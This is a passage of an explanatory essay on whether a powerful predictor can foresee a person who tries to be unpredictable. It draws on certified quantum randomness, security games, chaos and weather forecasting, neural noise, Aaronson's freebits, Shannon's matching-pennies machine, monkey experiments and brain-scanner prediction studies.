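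Physicists can use a Bell test to certify the process that produces the numbers. Two devices, placed some distance apart, each receive one of two questions at random and must answer 0 or 1 before any signal from the other could arrive. They win if their answers match, except that when both receive the second question, their answers must differ. Devices that follow a prepared list of answers can win on at most three of the four combinations of questions, or 75% of the time. Devices that use entangled particles can win up to about 85% of the time. If the devices reliably win more than 75% of the time, nobody, including the manufacturer, can have fixed all their answers in advance.

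The test's questions have to be random too, so it seems circular. Earlier experiments assumed a supply of perfect random bits and produced more of them. In 2012 Roger Colbeck and Renner showed that imperfect randomness is enough. According to *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), their protocol works if each bit's probability of being 1 is within 5.8 percentage points of 50%.

Kulikov and colleagues, whose group at ETH Zurich includes Renner, did this kind of amplification with two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart. They allowed for questions with a bias of up to 0.75 percentage points and ran 1.34 billion trials in about nine hours. The devices scored the equivalent of winning 78.4% of the time. The team extracted 20,431,465 bits from the answers, with a one in a trillion chance that the procedure had failed. *Quantum Random Number Generators* gives the figure as 45 million bits,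 probably from the version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The smaller number would be enough for Bob to make a hundred choices a day for about 560 years.

This result is impressive, but it would make little difference to Bob's score. If he had directly used a source with a bias of 0.75 points, Alice could have won at most 0.015 of a penny a round. Its benefit is that he no longer has to trust the manufacturer of the quantum devices. He still has to assume that the questions weren't completely determined in advance by something Alice knows, and no experiment could prove that to someone who believed everything was.

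Kavuri and colleagues run a public service in Colorado that performs Bell tests on pairs of photons and publishes certified random bits, 512 at a time. It succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days. Their guarantee assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that the choice of questions is independent of the devices, and that the clocks and recording equipment are accurate and secure. Alice can read the published bits too, but Bob could still use them against a sealed forecast. If she has to seal her forecast at nine o'clock and he follows the first bit published after eleven, she will be right only half the time, even if she knows his entire plan.

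Another method of certifying randomness fails against a predictor with enough computing power. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, sent random calculations over the internet to a 56-qubit quantum computer and required an average response time of at most 2.2 seconds. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would have needed about 100 seconds for each calculation. Quick and sufficiently accurate responses were therefore evidence that they came from a quantum computer and contained fresh randomness. The team, which included Aaronson, certified 71,313 bits this way.

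They said that this assumes an adversary with limited computing power and a limited set of strategies. By their formula, a server about 14 times as fast as Frontier could pass the test by ordinary simulation, and its answers could then be pseudorandom numbers that its owner knew in advance. If Alice owns the server and has far more computing power than Bob, the certificate is worthless. But she would need that computing power at the time. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) describes a related protocol and notes that its computational assumptions have to hold only during the experiment, so a faster computer built later couldn't invalidate the result.

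*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) is more sceptical and argues that an adversary could fairly easily fake the quantum performance that such certificates depend on. It adds that it is easy to extract randomness from a trusted physical source. Bob has such a source if he tosses his own coin where Alice can't watch, so he needs certification only if he gets his random bits from someone else.

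### Defending without knowing which door

Alice can't predict how the coin will land, but she may well be able to predict that Bob will toss one. She can also safely announce "50% left", because the forecast stays true after he hears it. Scriven accepted that some forecasts about an avoider are safe, such as that he will choose one of the available options, but argued that a predictor can be confident only if the forecast isn't very specific. An unspecific forecast may still be enough for a guard.

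Alice can often work out which options Bob will consider. A burglar won't toss a coin between a jeweller's and an empty warehouse, because he gains nothing by surprising the guard at a place with nothing to steal. The more Alice knows about what Bob wants, the fewer places she has to protect. Working out his options is ordinary prediction, and more computing power may well help with it.

She can then try to cover every option on the list, but in Scriven's missile example this works far worse than guessing. A full set of interceptors has a 75% chance of protecting the city it guards. Having to guess which city to guard cuts the chance of success to 37.5% with two possible targets and 15% with five. Dividing the interceptors between two cities gives only a 5% chance. Scriven put it at 2.5%, which looks like a slip, because he multiplied the 5% by the 50% chance of guessing the right city, and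 a defender who protects both cities doesn't have to guess.

If the defender has k full sets of interceptors for n cities, the chance of stopping an attack is 75% × k/n. With two sets for two cities, the chance returns to 75% and the attacker's coin no longer matters. With five cities, the defender needs five sets to keep that chance, and computing power can't supply the three that are missing. Scriven therefore advised avoiders to increase the number of options and conceal what they are, even though adding smaller cities makes the average target less valuable to the attacker.

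A guard that can't cover everything can randomize too. Suppose the compound with two gates and one sentry has $30,000 behind the north gate and $10,000 behind the south gate. Bob gets the money if he picks the unguarded gate and nothing otherwise. If the sentry is always at the north gate, Bob goes south and takes $10,000. If a fair coin toss decides where the sentry stands, he goes north and makes $15,000 on average. If the sentry is at the north gate with probability c, he expects $30,000 × (1 − c) by going north and $10,000 × c by going south. These amounts are equal when c is 75%, and Bob then expects only $7,500 at either gate.

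Alice can do this without forecasting Bob's choice, because she only needs to know what each gate is worth to him. She can even publish the 75%, as long as he can't see where the sentry is that night. This also reduces the problem of a guard revealing its forecasts by acting on them, because the sentry's position no longer reflects a forecast about Bob.

Researchers call situations like this security games. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize checkpoints on the approach roads and dog patrols in the terminals, with more weight on the more important targets. Attacks on airports are so rare that it is hard to measure how many the program has prevented, but it does keep an attacker from learning a fixed schedule by watching.

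The guard needs random bits of its own. Budinich and Fortnow show that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, a player who can calculate for much longer than the opponent needs only a very short seed of such bits, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Alice could therefore safely use a short seed against Bob, but he would need a longer one against her.

She can also look for something all of Bob's options have in common. If he tosses a coin to decide which of two cities to release a pathogen in, he still has to obtain the pathogen first. A guard can stop him at that stage without predicting the coin toss.

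A plan with several steps gives the guard several chances to catch someone, even when no single step is common to all the options. Suppose Bob has to make five deliveries, each at one of two places he picks by tossing a coin, and Alice can watch only one place each time. She has a 50% chance of catching him at each delivery, so his chance of completing all five is 1 in 32. If he had to make only one delivery, his chance would be 1 in 2.

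## Noise in the brain and chaos in the surroundings

Bob can be hard to predict without trying to be. Suppose he decides, three weeks ahead, to go left unless it is raining at noon. Alice may know his rule and still not know whether it will rain. Or suppose he likes both doors about equally, and he goes right because a few cells in his brain happened to fire a moment early. In both cases, Bob has no secret that Alice could learn by watching him.

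### How long a forecast lasts

The weather is chaotic, which means that it follows fixed laws but small errors about its present state grow exponentially. If Alice's measurements are off by δ and errors grow at a rate λ, her forecast is off by δ × e^(λt) after a time t. Let Δ be the largest error she can tolerate. Her forecast reaches it after

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

This is the prediction horizon. Beyond it she may as well quote the long-run average.

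If errors double every day, T is the number of doublings between δ and Δ. Suppose Alice knows today's temperature to within a quarter of a degree, and her forecast is useless once it is 8 degrees off. The error goes from 0.25 to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so her horizon is five days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and extend her horizon to about 15 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add another ten days. To forecast a year ahead, she would have to measure about 10¹⁰⁸ times more precisely than she does now.

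Computing power doesn't appear in the formula. If Alice's machine already does the calculation accurately, one a million times as fast would give her the same five-day forecast, only sooner. As the meteorologist Lorenz (1975) explained, if we can't tell from observations which of several present states is the true one, we have no basis for saying which later state will follow.

Real forecasters have gained a lot from faster computers, because more calculation can reduce the flaws in their models and combine old observations with new ones to estimate the present more accurately. But to forecast ten days further ahead this way, Alice would have to make her estimate a thousand times more accurate using records she already has, and those records contain a limited amount of information.

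Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos to argue that even a superintelligent machine would have limits of this kind. If each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to ten centimetres in about 13 bounces. A good player doesn't need to forecast that far, because he can catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim again, which resets the error. Similarly, a guard that can keep watching Bob and step in late needs to predict only twelve minutes ahead if its sentry takes twelve minutes to reach the gate.

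### A limit that better instruments can't move

By the formula above, Alice can always predict further ahead if she can get enough precision. Lorenz made a stronger claim in 1969, proposing that some flows follow fixed laws but can't be distinguished by observation from flows governed partly by chance. In his proposal, two almost identical states of such a flow become, within a limited time, as different as two states picked at random, and starting them closer together can't extend that limit. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that his better-known 1963 model can't address this claim because its equations don't describe how large and small movements of a fluid affect each other.

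This can happen when errors double faster at smaller scales, as *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* puts it, and spread from small scales to large ones. Suppose an error in the positions of storms takes seven days to ruin the forecast for a whole continent. An error at half that scale takes three and a half days to become an error about storms, an error at a quarter of the scale takes half as long again, and so on. If Alice measures every scale down to the tenth, her horizon is

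7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … ≈ 13.99 days

and if she measures infinitely many, it is 14. Measuring the second scale bought her three and a half days, but measuring every scale beyond the tenth would add only about 20 minutes.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages of error growth that physicists have found in detailed simulations, and the real atmosphere seems to work in roughly the same way. Tiny errors first grow in thunderstorms and other places where moist air rises, and within 6 to 12 hours the simulated clouds no longer match. The errors then spread outward in waves. Finally, they grow until, after about two weeks, they affect even the largest weather patterns.

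Today's forecasts have not yet reached this limit. Selz and Craig report an estimate that the smallest scales become the main source of trouble only when errors in the starting state fall to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found, in simulations of two winter storms, that forecasts may often fail because of errors at large scales. Lorenz's model also has a known weakness. He used equations for a two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a distribution of energy across scales that critics think doesn't fit those equations. Whether a flow has a finite horizon depends on that distribution, so his argument alone doesn't establish whether the atmosphere has one.

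### The two-week limit and machine learning

Weather models that learn from decades of past weather, instead of solving the equations of physics, have reopened the question. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested one called GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that had actually followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the present weather, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days and were useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

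Vonich and Hakim suggested that the atmosphere may be predictable at large scales for much longer than two weeks. GraphCast itself is chaotic, and the effect of a small change in its starting state doubles about once a day. This doubling is presumably why Vonich and Hakim needed extra digits, since longer forecasts required ever finer adjustments.

Even on this reading, the result would not give Alice a 30-day forecast. Vonich and Hakim found the right starting states by using the weather that followed. Someone forecasting today would have to find the starting state from today's observations, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can do that.

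Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the result further. For 36 dates, they left the starting state alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast instead, again fitting each forecast to the known outcome. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. A separate adjustment for each day cut it by 87%. So a good fit in hindsight doesn't show that they had found the true state of the atmosphere.

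Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting changes to the starting state only when these improved the forecasts of a second model, Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states alone fell to 31%, which suggests that many of the original changes had been making up for GraphCast's own flaws. They now say they are unsure about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

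Critics also objected that these models lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. Selz and Craig ran six of them from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physical model, such differences grew explosively around storms. Some of the machine-learning models showed neither fast early growth nor any sign of a limit. Others showed both, but only because of numerical noise, and in some of those the behaviour depended on the type of processor.

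Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this to weather records that leave out small, fast movements. A model trained on these records learns how those movements affect the large patterns on average, but not how they amplify errors. The researchers tested this explanation on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given all the variables reproduced the explosive growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network given only the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern, with useful forecasts for 9.3 days from the version that moves forward a day at a time and for 2.0 days from the version that moves an hour at a time.

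These models have learned a smoother version of the atmosphere, and are therefore poor evidence about how long the real one is predictable. They do give good reason to think that a forecaster can do better by ignoring small details than by trying to follow them. If Bob's choice depends on rain in three weeks, Alice should still assume that she can't do much better than predicting from the usual frequency of rain at that time of year. If it rains on 30% of such days, she predicts "left" and is right 70% of the time. She can improve on this by waiting until the day is close enough for her to forecast the rain.

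### One extra spike

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. Whether a neuron fires a spike depends on sodium channels, tiny gates in its membrane that neuroscientists model as opening and closing at random. Even when a neuron fires, the spike often fails to release any chemical signal at the synapse, the junction with the next cell.

Michael London and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to Perturbations In Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex*, measured how far such an accident spreads. They recorded from inside single neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers, and estimated the chance that one extra incoming spike would make a neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't have. That chance is small, but each neuron sends its spikes to more than a thousand others, and they estimated that one extra spike causes about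 28 more in the cells it reaches. In a second experiment, they placed one electrode inside a neuron and another outside it, and detected a rise in the firing of the surrounding network after a single spike.

If this growth continued unchecked, the number of affected spikes would pass the number of neurons in a human brain, about 86 billion, in eight steps, which take less than a tenth of a second at a hundredth of a second each. That can't happen, because other neurons suppress activity and many of the affected cells would have fired soon anyway. But the calculation shows how briefly exact spike times may be predictable. If Alice's scan of Bob's brain were perfect except for one missing spike, her simulation might soon have most of the spikes at the wrong times, however fast it ran.

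London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, independently of what the animal senses. They argued that a brain this noisy can't rely on the exact timing of ordinary spikes, so the cortex probably uses mainly the rate at which neurons fire. This makes it harder to use the noise to prove that people are unpredictable, because it gives a reason to expect that decisions don't depend on single spikes.

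### Quantum states that nobody can copy

One could still hope to measure every gate in Bob's brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson thinks quantum theory may be necessary to explain why brains are hard to predict, though he quotes a commenter who finds it excessive because there are so many ordinary reasons. Somebody can always answer a practical difficulty by imagining better technology, such as tiny robots that scan a brain from inside, so a lasting obstacle would have to come from the laws of physics.

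His candidate is the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any device that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The state of a quantum bit, or qubit, depends on continuously variable numbers, but measuring it yields one ordinary bit and destroys the rest of the information. If Bob's choice depended on the state of a qubit in his head, Alice couldn't copy that state in advance and experiment on the copy.

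Ordinary quantum chance isn't what Aaronson is looking for. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds precisely, and he counts a system with known odds as mechanical. He wants what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has a reliable way to give even the probabilities. A qubit with this kind of uncertainty is what he calls a freebit. His proposal requires four things:

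1. The universe began in some quantum state, and nobody can give reliable probabilities for all of it.
2. Some qubits have come down to us from that beginning without passing through any large object whose measurement would have revealed their probabilities.
3. These qubits affect small events in the brain, such as the opening of a sodium channel.
4. Chaotic activity in the brain amplifies the effect until it changes what a person does.

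The second requirement is the most demanding. Suppose physicists can't explain a drift in the polarization of a beam of light, and then trace it to a laser in the next room. The drift may have begun with a freebit, but that no longer matters, because Alice could have measured the laser without disturbing it and used the result to calculate the odds. Most of the light and other particles that reach us come from objects such as the sun, so Alice could calculate their probabilities in the same way.

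Aaronson's best example of a possible exception is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe that reaches everyone on the surface of the earth. He sees two serious objections to it. First, the radiation was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so he would have to explain how a freebit survived until then and why the hot gas that emitted the radiation doesn't count as a measurable object like the laser. Second, people deep in a mine would be shielded from the radiation, so they could become predictable if it were the only source of freebits. He concludes that the radiation could be at most part of what makes people unpredictable.

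A reader raised the first objection in the comments on the blog post where Aaronson announced *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. The reader wrote that physicists understand the hot gas well, so it seems to block any freebits from earlier. Aaronson replied that he had worried about this a great deal. He distrusts arguments that heat must have erased all interesting information, because Stephen Hawking made one about black holes that now looks wrong. But he agreed that if a closer study of the gas ruled the idea out, the radiation could not carry freebits.

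Another reader asked whether his dog has free will. Aaronson said he was willing to say that even a gerbil has this kind of unpredictability, so the proposal would not single out humans. But he wants his definition to exclude the weather, because forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated probabilities for it despite the chaos.

The proposal would fail if a survey of every route from the early universe to us showed that all of them pass through something measurable. It would also fail if an outside observer learned to predict human brains as well as one can predict a computer with a random-number generator, which means getting all the probabilities right. Finally, it would fail if the apparent randomness of sodium channels turned out to come from ordinary details that Alice could measure harmlessly. Neuroscientists don't know whether it does. When the philosopher Mark Balaguer asked several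 of them, they told him that the answer was unknown or that it was a question for physicists.

Aaronson says he is sceptical of the picture, and claims only that it is sensible and testable. His caution seems fair, since the picture has no positive evidence behind it and each of the four requirements could fail separately. Freebits would also change the two-door game less than one might expect. A fair quantum coin already holds Alice to 50%, and she can still average 50% against a freebit by picking her forecasts with a fair coin. But she would lose the ability to work out the odds beforehand. That would matter to a guard deciding where to put a few sentries, because it couldn't tell a choice that is 90% likely to go one way from one that is evenly balanced.

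### What noise leaves alone

Most of the noise may never affect a decision, whatever its source. Suppose 10,000 neurons vote on which door Bob takes, and each independently has a 52% chance of voting "left". On average, 5,200 vote left. This total typically varies by about 50 votes, and "right" would win only if it fell by four times that amount, which happens about once in 30,000 choices. Alice can therefore predict the result with near certainty, even though each vote is almost as random as a coin toss.

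Suppose instead that each neuron has only a 50.1% chance of voting "left". The expected total is 5,010, the variation is still about 50, and Bob goes right 42% of the time. The same amount of noise that makes no practical difference when he has a clear preference can decide his choice when he hardly has one. People have a clear preference in many of the choices they make. For example, Lloyd's wife could foresee his choice of a half plate of chile rellenos, which years of random spikes had presumably not changed.

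This argument depends heavily on the neurons being independent. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical variation in the total rises from 50 votes to about 500. With a 52% lean, Bob then goes right about 35% of the time instead of once in 30,000. Adding neurons hardly helps, because noise that they share doesn't cancel. Real neurons do share noise, since they receive spikes from many of the same cells. London's 28 extra spikes are an example of how one accident can affect many cells at once. So averaging makes decisions much more stable than spikes, but we can't work out how much more from the number of neurons alone.

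Noise must also change Bob's choice to make Alice's prediction wrong. If it makes him reach for the left-hand door a second earlier, her card is still right. A predictor that had to foresee his exact path across the room would fail constantly, but Alice only has to predict which door he picks. Most differences in the timing of a step or the wording of a sentence likewise don't affect the choice being predicted.

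Some small differences in what Bob does don't fade, because other people and events respond to them. If he leaves the house ten seconds later, he may miss a train, and with it a conversation that would have changed his mind. His surroundings can amplify a difference that his brain would have absorbed. This takes time and the right circumstances, so it limits forecasts for next year much more than forecasts for the next minute. It also has little effect on a choice that Bob would make after almost any conversation. He can make such details matter by tying his choice to one of them, but then he is randomizing on purpose.

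More computing power can help Alice learn which of Bob's choices are stable. She simulates him a thousand times, each time with slightly different noise, much as weather centres run many forecasts from slightly different starting states. If he goes left in 990 of the runs, she can ignore the noise. If he goes left in 520, his choice is close to even. A million times as many runs would tell her the probability to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, but if it is 52%, she will still be wrong 48% of the time.

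She may need to know only the probability. Meteorologists distinguish the weather on a given day from the climate, the pattern of weather over many years. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next July, but farmers can plan for a dry month. Forecasts between these two timescales can also be useful. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) presents a model for forecasts from two weeks to two months ahead that predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather and discards the fine detail. It did about as well as the leading European physical forecasts, and beat them on several measures for weeks five and six.

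Alice could forecast Bob the same way. If she knows that he will try the gate some time this month, she can hire a second sentry for the month without knowing which morning he will come. A shop doesn't need to know which customer will steal, and an insurer doesn't need to know which driver will crash. For purposes like these, noise in single decisions hardly affects the forecast, because it averages out across many decisions just as it does across neurons. The same warning applies, though, because one rumour that moves everybody at once can make a thousand people as unpredictable as one.

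Averages help least with a rare event that happens once. If one person in a million would release a pathogen, a guard can know that figure exactly and still not know whom to stop. The weather models have a similar weakness. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that they fail on unprecedented extremes, and ask whether missing detail in the training data is part of the reason. If that person has been determined for months, noise in his neurons won't keep the guard from identifying him, and a guard with more data and computing power may well do so. If he is wavering, and missing a train could change his decision, the guard may have only a probability to go on until shortly before the release.

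## How well machines have predicted people who try not to be predicted

In the 1950s two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, each built a machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. The machine fixed its guess in secret before the person chose, so each round was a small version of Alice's sealed envelope. The machines usually won, even though the players knew they were being predicted and had far more computing power in their heads than the machines had in their relays.

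### Sixteen bits of memory

Shannon described his machine in a 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). The machine sorted recent play into eight situations, according to whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. For each situation, it recorded whether the person then repeated their choice or changed it. If they had done the same thing the last two times that situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

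Suppose Bob wins with "left", plays "left" again and loses, and then switches to "right". If he also switches the next time he wins, repeats his choice and loses, the machine will predict a switch the third time. It stored Bob's last two responses in each of eight such situations, which took sixteen bits, and it stored almost nothing else about him.

Hagelbarger's machine was older and more elaborate. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains that the machine kept a running count, for each situation, of whether repeating or changing its own play would have won. It followed the count if it had won the last two times in that situation, followed it with probability 3/4 if it had won once, and played at random if it had lost both. This last rule limited its losses to a player who had worked out what it was doing.

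Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) describes a machine that won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. Luck alone would produce a lead that large less than once in ten billion attempts, but the machine gained an average of only 0.07 of a penny per play. The score of 55 to 45 that often appears in accounts of Hagelbarger's and Shannon's machines comes from a match between the two, which Shannon's won.

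Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and got almost the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. They then wrote a predictor that could search the whole game for repeated patterns of any length. It beat Shannon's machine by a modest margin, averaging 113.7 to 86.3 over 200 plays. In 2,000 predictions, it relied on a pattern five plays long only 12 times. Each play has four possible descriptions (same or different, won or lost), so there are 1,024 possible histories of five plays, and most of them never come up twice in a game of 200. To do better, the predictor needed a longer record or some prior knowledge of how its opponents behave, and a faster computer wouldn't have helped much.

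Breazu and colleagues also tried their predictor on a few people. It usually won, but they didn't publish the scores because they varied too much from person to person to be statistically meaningful. A later program for Shannon's game beat 27 of 30 volunteers, but a small advantage is enough to win that often. A predictor that is right 55% of the time will win about nine in ten matches of 200 rounds.

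The old machines had no advantage in computing power. A player who knew Shannon's rule could have kept track of the sixteen bits with a pencil, worked out each bet and done the opposite, as Scriven recommended. People lost because they didn't know the rule and had habits they hadn't noticed. An avoider who improvises is therefore at risk from a predictor with more data and computing power, which could look for many more habits than Shannon's machine did.

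### Trying to be random

Psychologists have often asked people to imitate a series of coin tosses. Willem Wagenaar surveyed these experiments in 1972 and found that people usually failed, most often by switching too much between heads and tails. In a later review, he and Maya Bar-Hillel put the typical rate of switching at around 60%, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

A sequence like that looks close to random, but Alice can guess right 60% of the time without a computer by always betting on a switch. She wins 0.2 of a penny a round on average.

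These people weren't trying to beat anyone, however. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu reported in 1992 that people playing matching pennies against each other made choices closer to random than people imitating a coin did. *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game* (Soltani, Lee and Wang, 2006) credits Allen Neuringer with showing in 1986 that people who get feedback on their sequences can learn to pass standard tests of randomness. So the habits that Hagelbarger and Shannon exploited aren't fixed. But standard tests look for a short list of simple patterns, and a sequence that passes them may still contain patterns that a stronger predictor would find.

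The results also depend on the opponent in ways that psychologists don't fully understand. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against computers. Earlier studies had commonly found that players repeat a choice that has just won and drop one that has just lost. Sundvall and Dyson's players instead played almost randomly against a computer they couldn't exploit. They learned to exploit a computer when they could, even when this meant going against those two habits.

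### Monkeys that became as random as they had to

The best evidence about what happens as a predictor improves comes from three rhesus monkeys that played matching pennies against a computer. *Prefrontal cortex and decision making in a mixed-strategy game* (Barraclough, Conroy and Lee, 2004) reports recordings from monkeys' brains during the game, and Soltani and colleagues describe the behaviour in detail. A monkey chose one of two green disks on a screen by looking at it, and got a drop of fruit juice if the computer had picked the same disk. The computer therefore tried to predict the monkey's choice and pick the other disk. The monkey saw the computer's pick only after choosing.

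The experimenters made the computer smarter in stages. At first it picked at random. Next it searched the monkey's earlier choices that day for patterns up to four choices long. Finally, it also looked at which of those choices had earned juice. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* reports that each monkey played between 28,344 and 70,111 rounds against each of the two versions that looked for patterns.

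| What the computer used | How often the monkeys copied the computer's last pick | How often the computer won |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random picks) | 51–67% | 50–51% |
| The monkey's past choices | 63–73% | 50–51% |
| Past choices and rewards | 53–57% | 52–53% |

When the computer picked at random, all three monkeys had a favourite disk, and one of them chose the right-hand disk 90% of the time. This didn't reduce their chance of winning against random picks. When the computer began to look for patterns in their choices, the preference almost disappeared. But the monkeys developed another habit, picking whatever the computer had picked in the previous round. The computer couldn't detect this habit at this stage because its analysis didn't include rewards, and over many days the monkeys did it more and more. When the computer began to take rewards into account, the monkeys largely stopped.

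So a predictor's record against one opponent may be a poor guide to how it would do after the opponent has adapted. A better predictor could have won 63–73% of rounds in the second stage by betting on the copying habit. Once a computer started exploiting the habit, betting on it would have won only 53–57%. The computer won even less, partly because it hedged. If it calculated that a monkey was 70% likely to go left, it went right only 70% of the time. This wins 58% of rounds, whereas going right every time would win 70%.

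People might not respond to a far more powerful Alice by becoming more random, as the monkeys did. The monkeys could adapt because they lost juice whenever the computer found a pattern, and they had tens of thousands of rounds in which to notice. A person who faces a guard once, over a choice that matters, gets no such training. The monkeys also never became perfectly random. All three still had small but statistically clear habits in the last stage, and the experiment doesn't show how many others a much better predictor would have found.

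### A duel with a brain scanner

A predictor can also use the brain activity of the person trying to avoid prediction. In the second before a person makes a spontaneous movement, electrodes on the scalp usually pick up a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016) had people play a game against a computer that used this signal.

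Ten people each sat facing a light, with a button on the floor. They won a point if they pressed the button with a foot while the light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used each person's brain recordings to train a program to recognize when that person was about to move. In the second stage, the program turned the light red whenever it detected that a movement was coming. In the third, the researchers told people that the computer could detect when they were preparing to move, and asked them to move unpredictably.

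In a review of this research, *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that people pressed on green in 66.5% of trials when the light was random, but in only 31% when the program controlled it. The warning before the third stage didn't help them. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which includes the team's own account, reports that when the program controlled the light, people pressed after it had turned red in about 20% of trials and began to move but stopped in time in about 15%. In the rest, they didn't visibly move. Trials without visible movement were about as common when the light was random, so the program's success didn't come simply from turning the light red more often.

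The predictor still didn't beat people outright, since they won more points than they lost. The red light showed them the prediction, and they could defy it by cancelling the movement if the light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If the light came later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before reaching the button. In some trials without visible movement, a separate brain signal showed that they had been preparing to move, which suggests that they had cancelled early.

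This is a laboratory version of the fork in the road to Alice's compound, where the sentry could wait until Bob was unable to turn back. The program could reveal a forecast and still be right, but only in the last fifth of a second. But *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial and may be impossible to identify in any single one, and advises against letting such a system trigger anything critical.

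In *Suppress Me if You Can*, researchers showed participants the size of their readiness potential after every movement and asked them to find a way of moving that made it as small as possible. The researchers found no evidence that anyone could shrink it. Someone trying to avoid prediction may therefore be unable to hide some of what a scanner detects, even with practice.

It is less clear what the signal means. Aaron Schurger and colleagues have argued that much of it is background noise that rises and falls, and triggers a movement when it gets high enough. If they are right, there is no early decision for a scanner to find, and more computing power couldn't predict the movement before the noise had built up. *Predict or classify* points out that researchers in many studies of this type line up their recordings by the moment of the button press, which leaves out every occasion when someone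 felt an urge to move and suppressed it. This can make brain activity look more predictive than it is. The duel largely avoids that problem because the program had to predict as the signals came in.

The duel tested predictions of when people would move. Predictions from brain scans of which of two actions people will choose have been less accurate. In an experiment by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, people in an MRI scanner chose freely between a left and a right button, and a program predicted their choice with about 60% accuracy up to seven seconds before they reported making it. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska later got comparable accuracy from a program that used only each person's previous responses. The scans had added little to this information, which Shannon's machine would also have recorded.

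Electrodes inside the brain have improved predictions by providing better measurements. Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from 1,019 neurons in 12 people, and 256 of these neurons were enough to predict an impending movement with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person was aware of deciding to move. The people weren't trying to avoid being predicted.

### How predictable people are when they aren't resisting

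Most research on predicting people involves participants who have no reason to care whether the prediction is right. Their behaviour is useful for estimating what a predictor might know about Bob before he starts trying to be unpredictable.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables about each. They asked the teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used four variables.

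All the teams had the same data, and sophisticated methods barely improved their predictions, so more computing power probably wouldn't have helped much either. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families at length and reported in 2024 why the predictions had failed. Some errors came from events and circumstances that the survey hadn't measured, and others from having too few families to learn from. A predictor with better records could reduce both kinds of error.

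In Denmark, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues (2024) later trained a model on much better records, covering the jobs, incomes and medical histories of about six million people. It predicted early deaths better than existing methods did. But dying isn't usually a choice, so this result is stronger evidence about what large records contain than about whether Alice could foresee what Bob will decide.

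### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 70% might be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent people are. If Bob answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday, no model that gives one fixed answer for him can be right both times. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach given such inconsistency.

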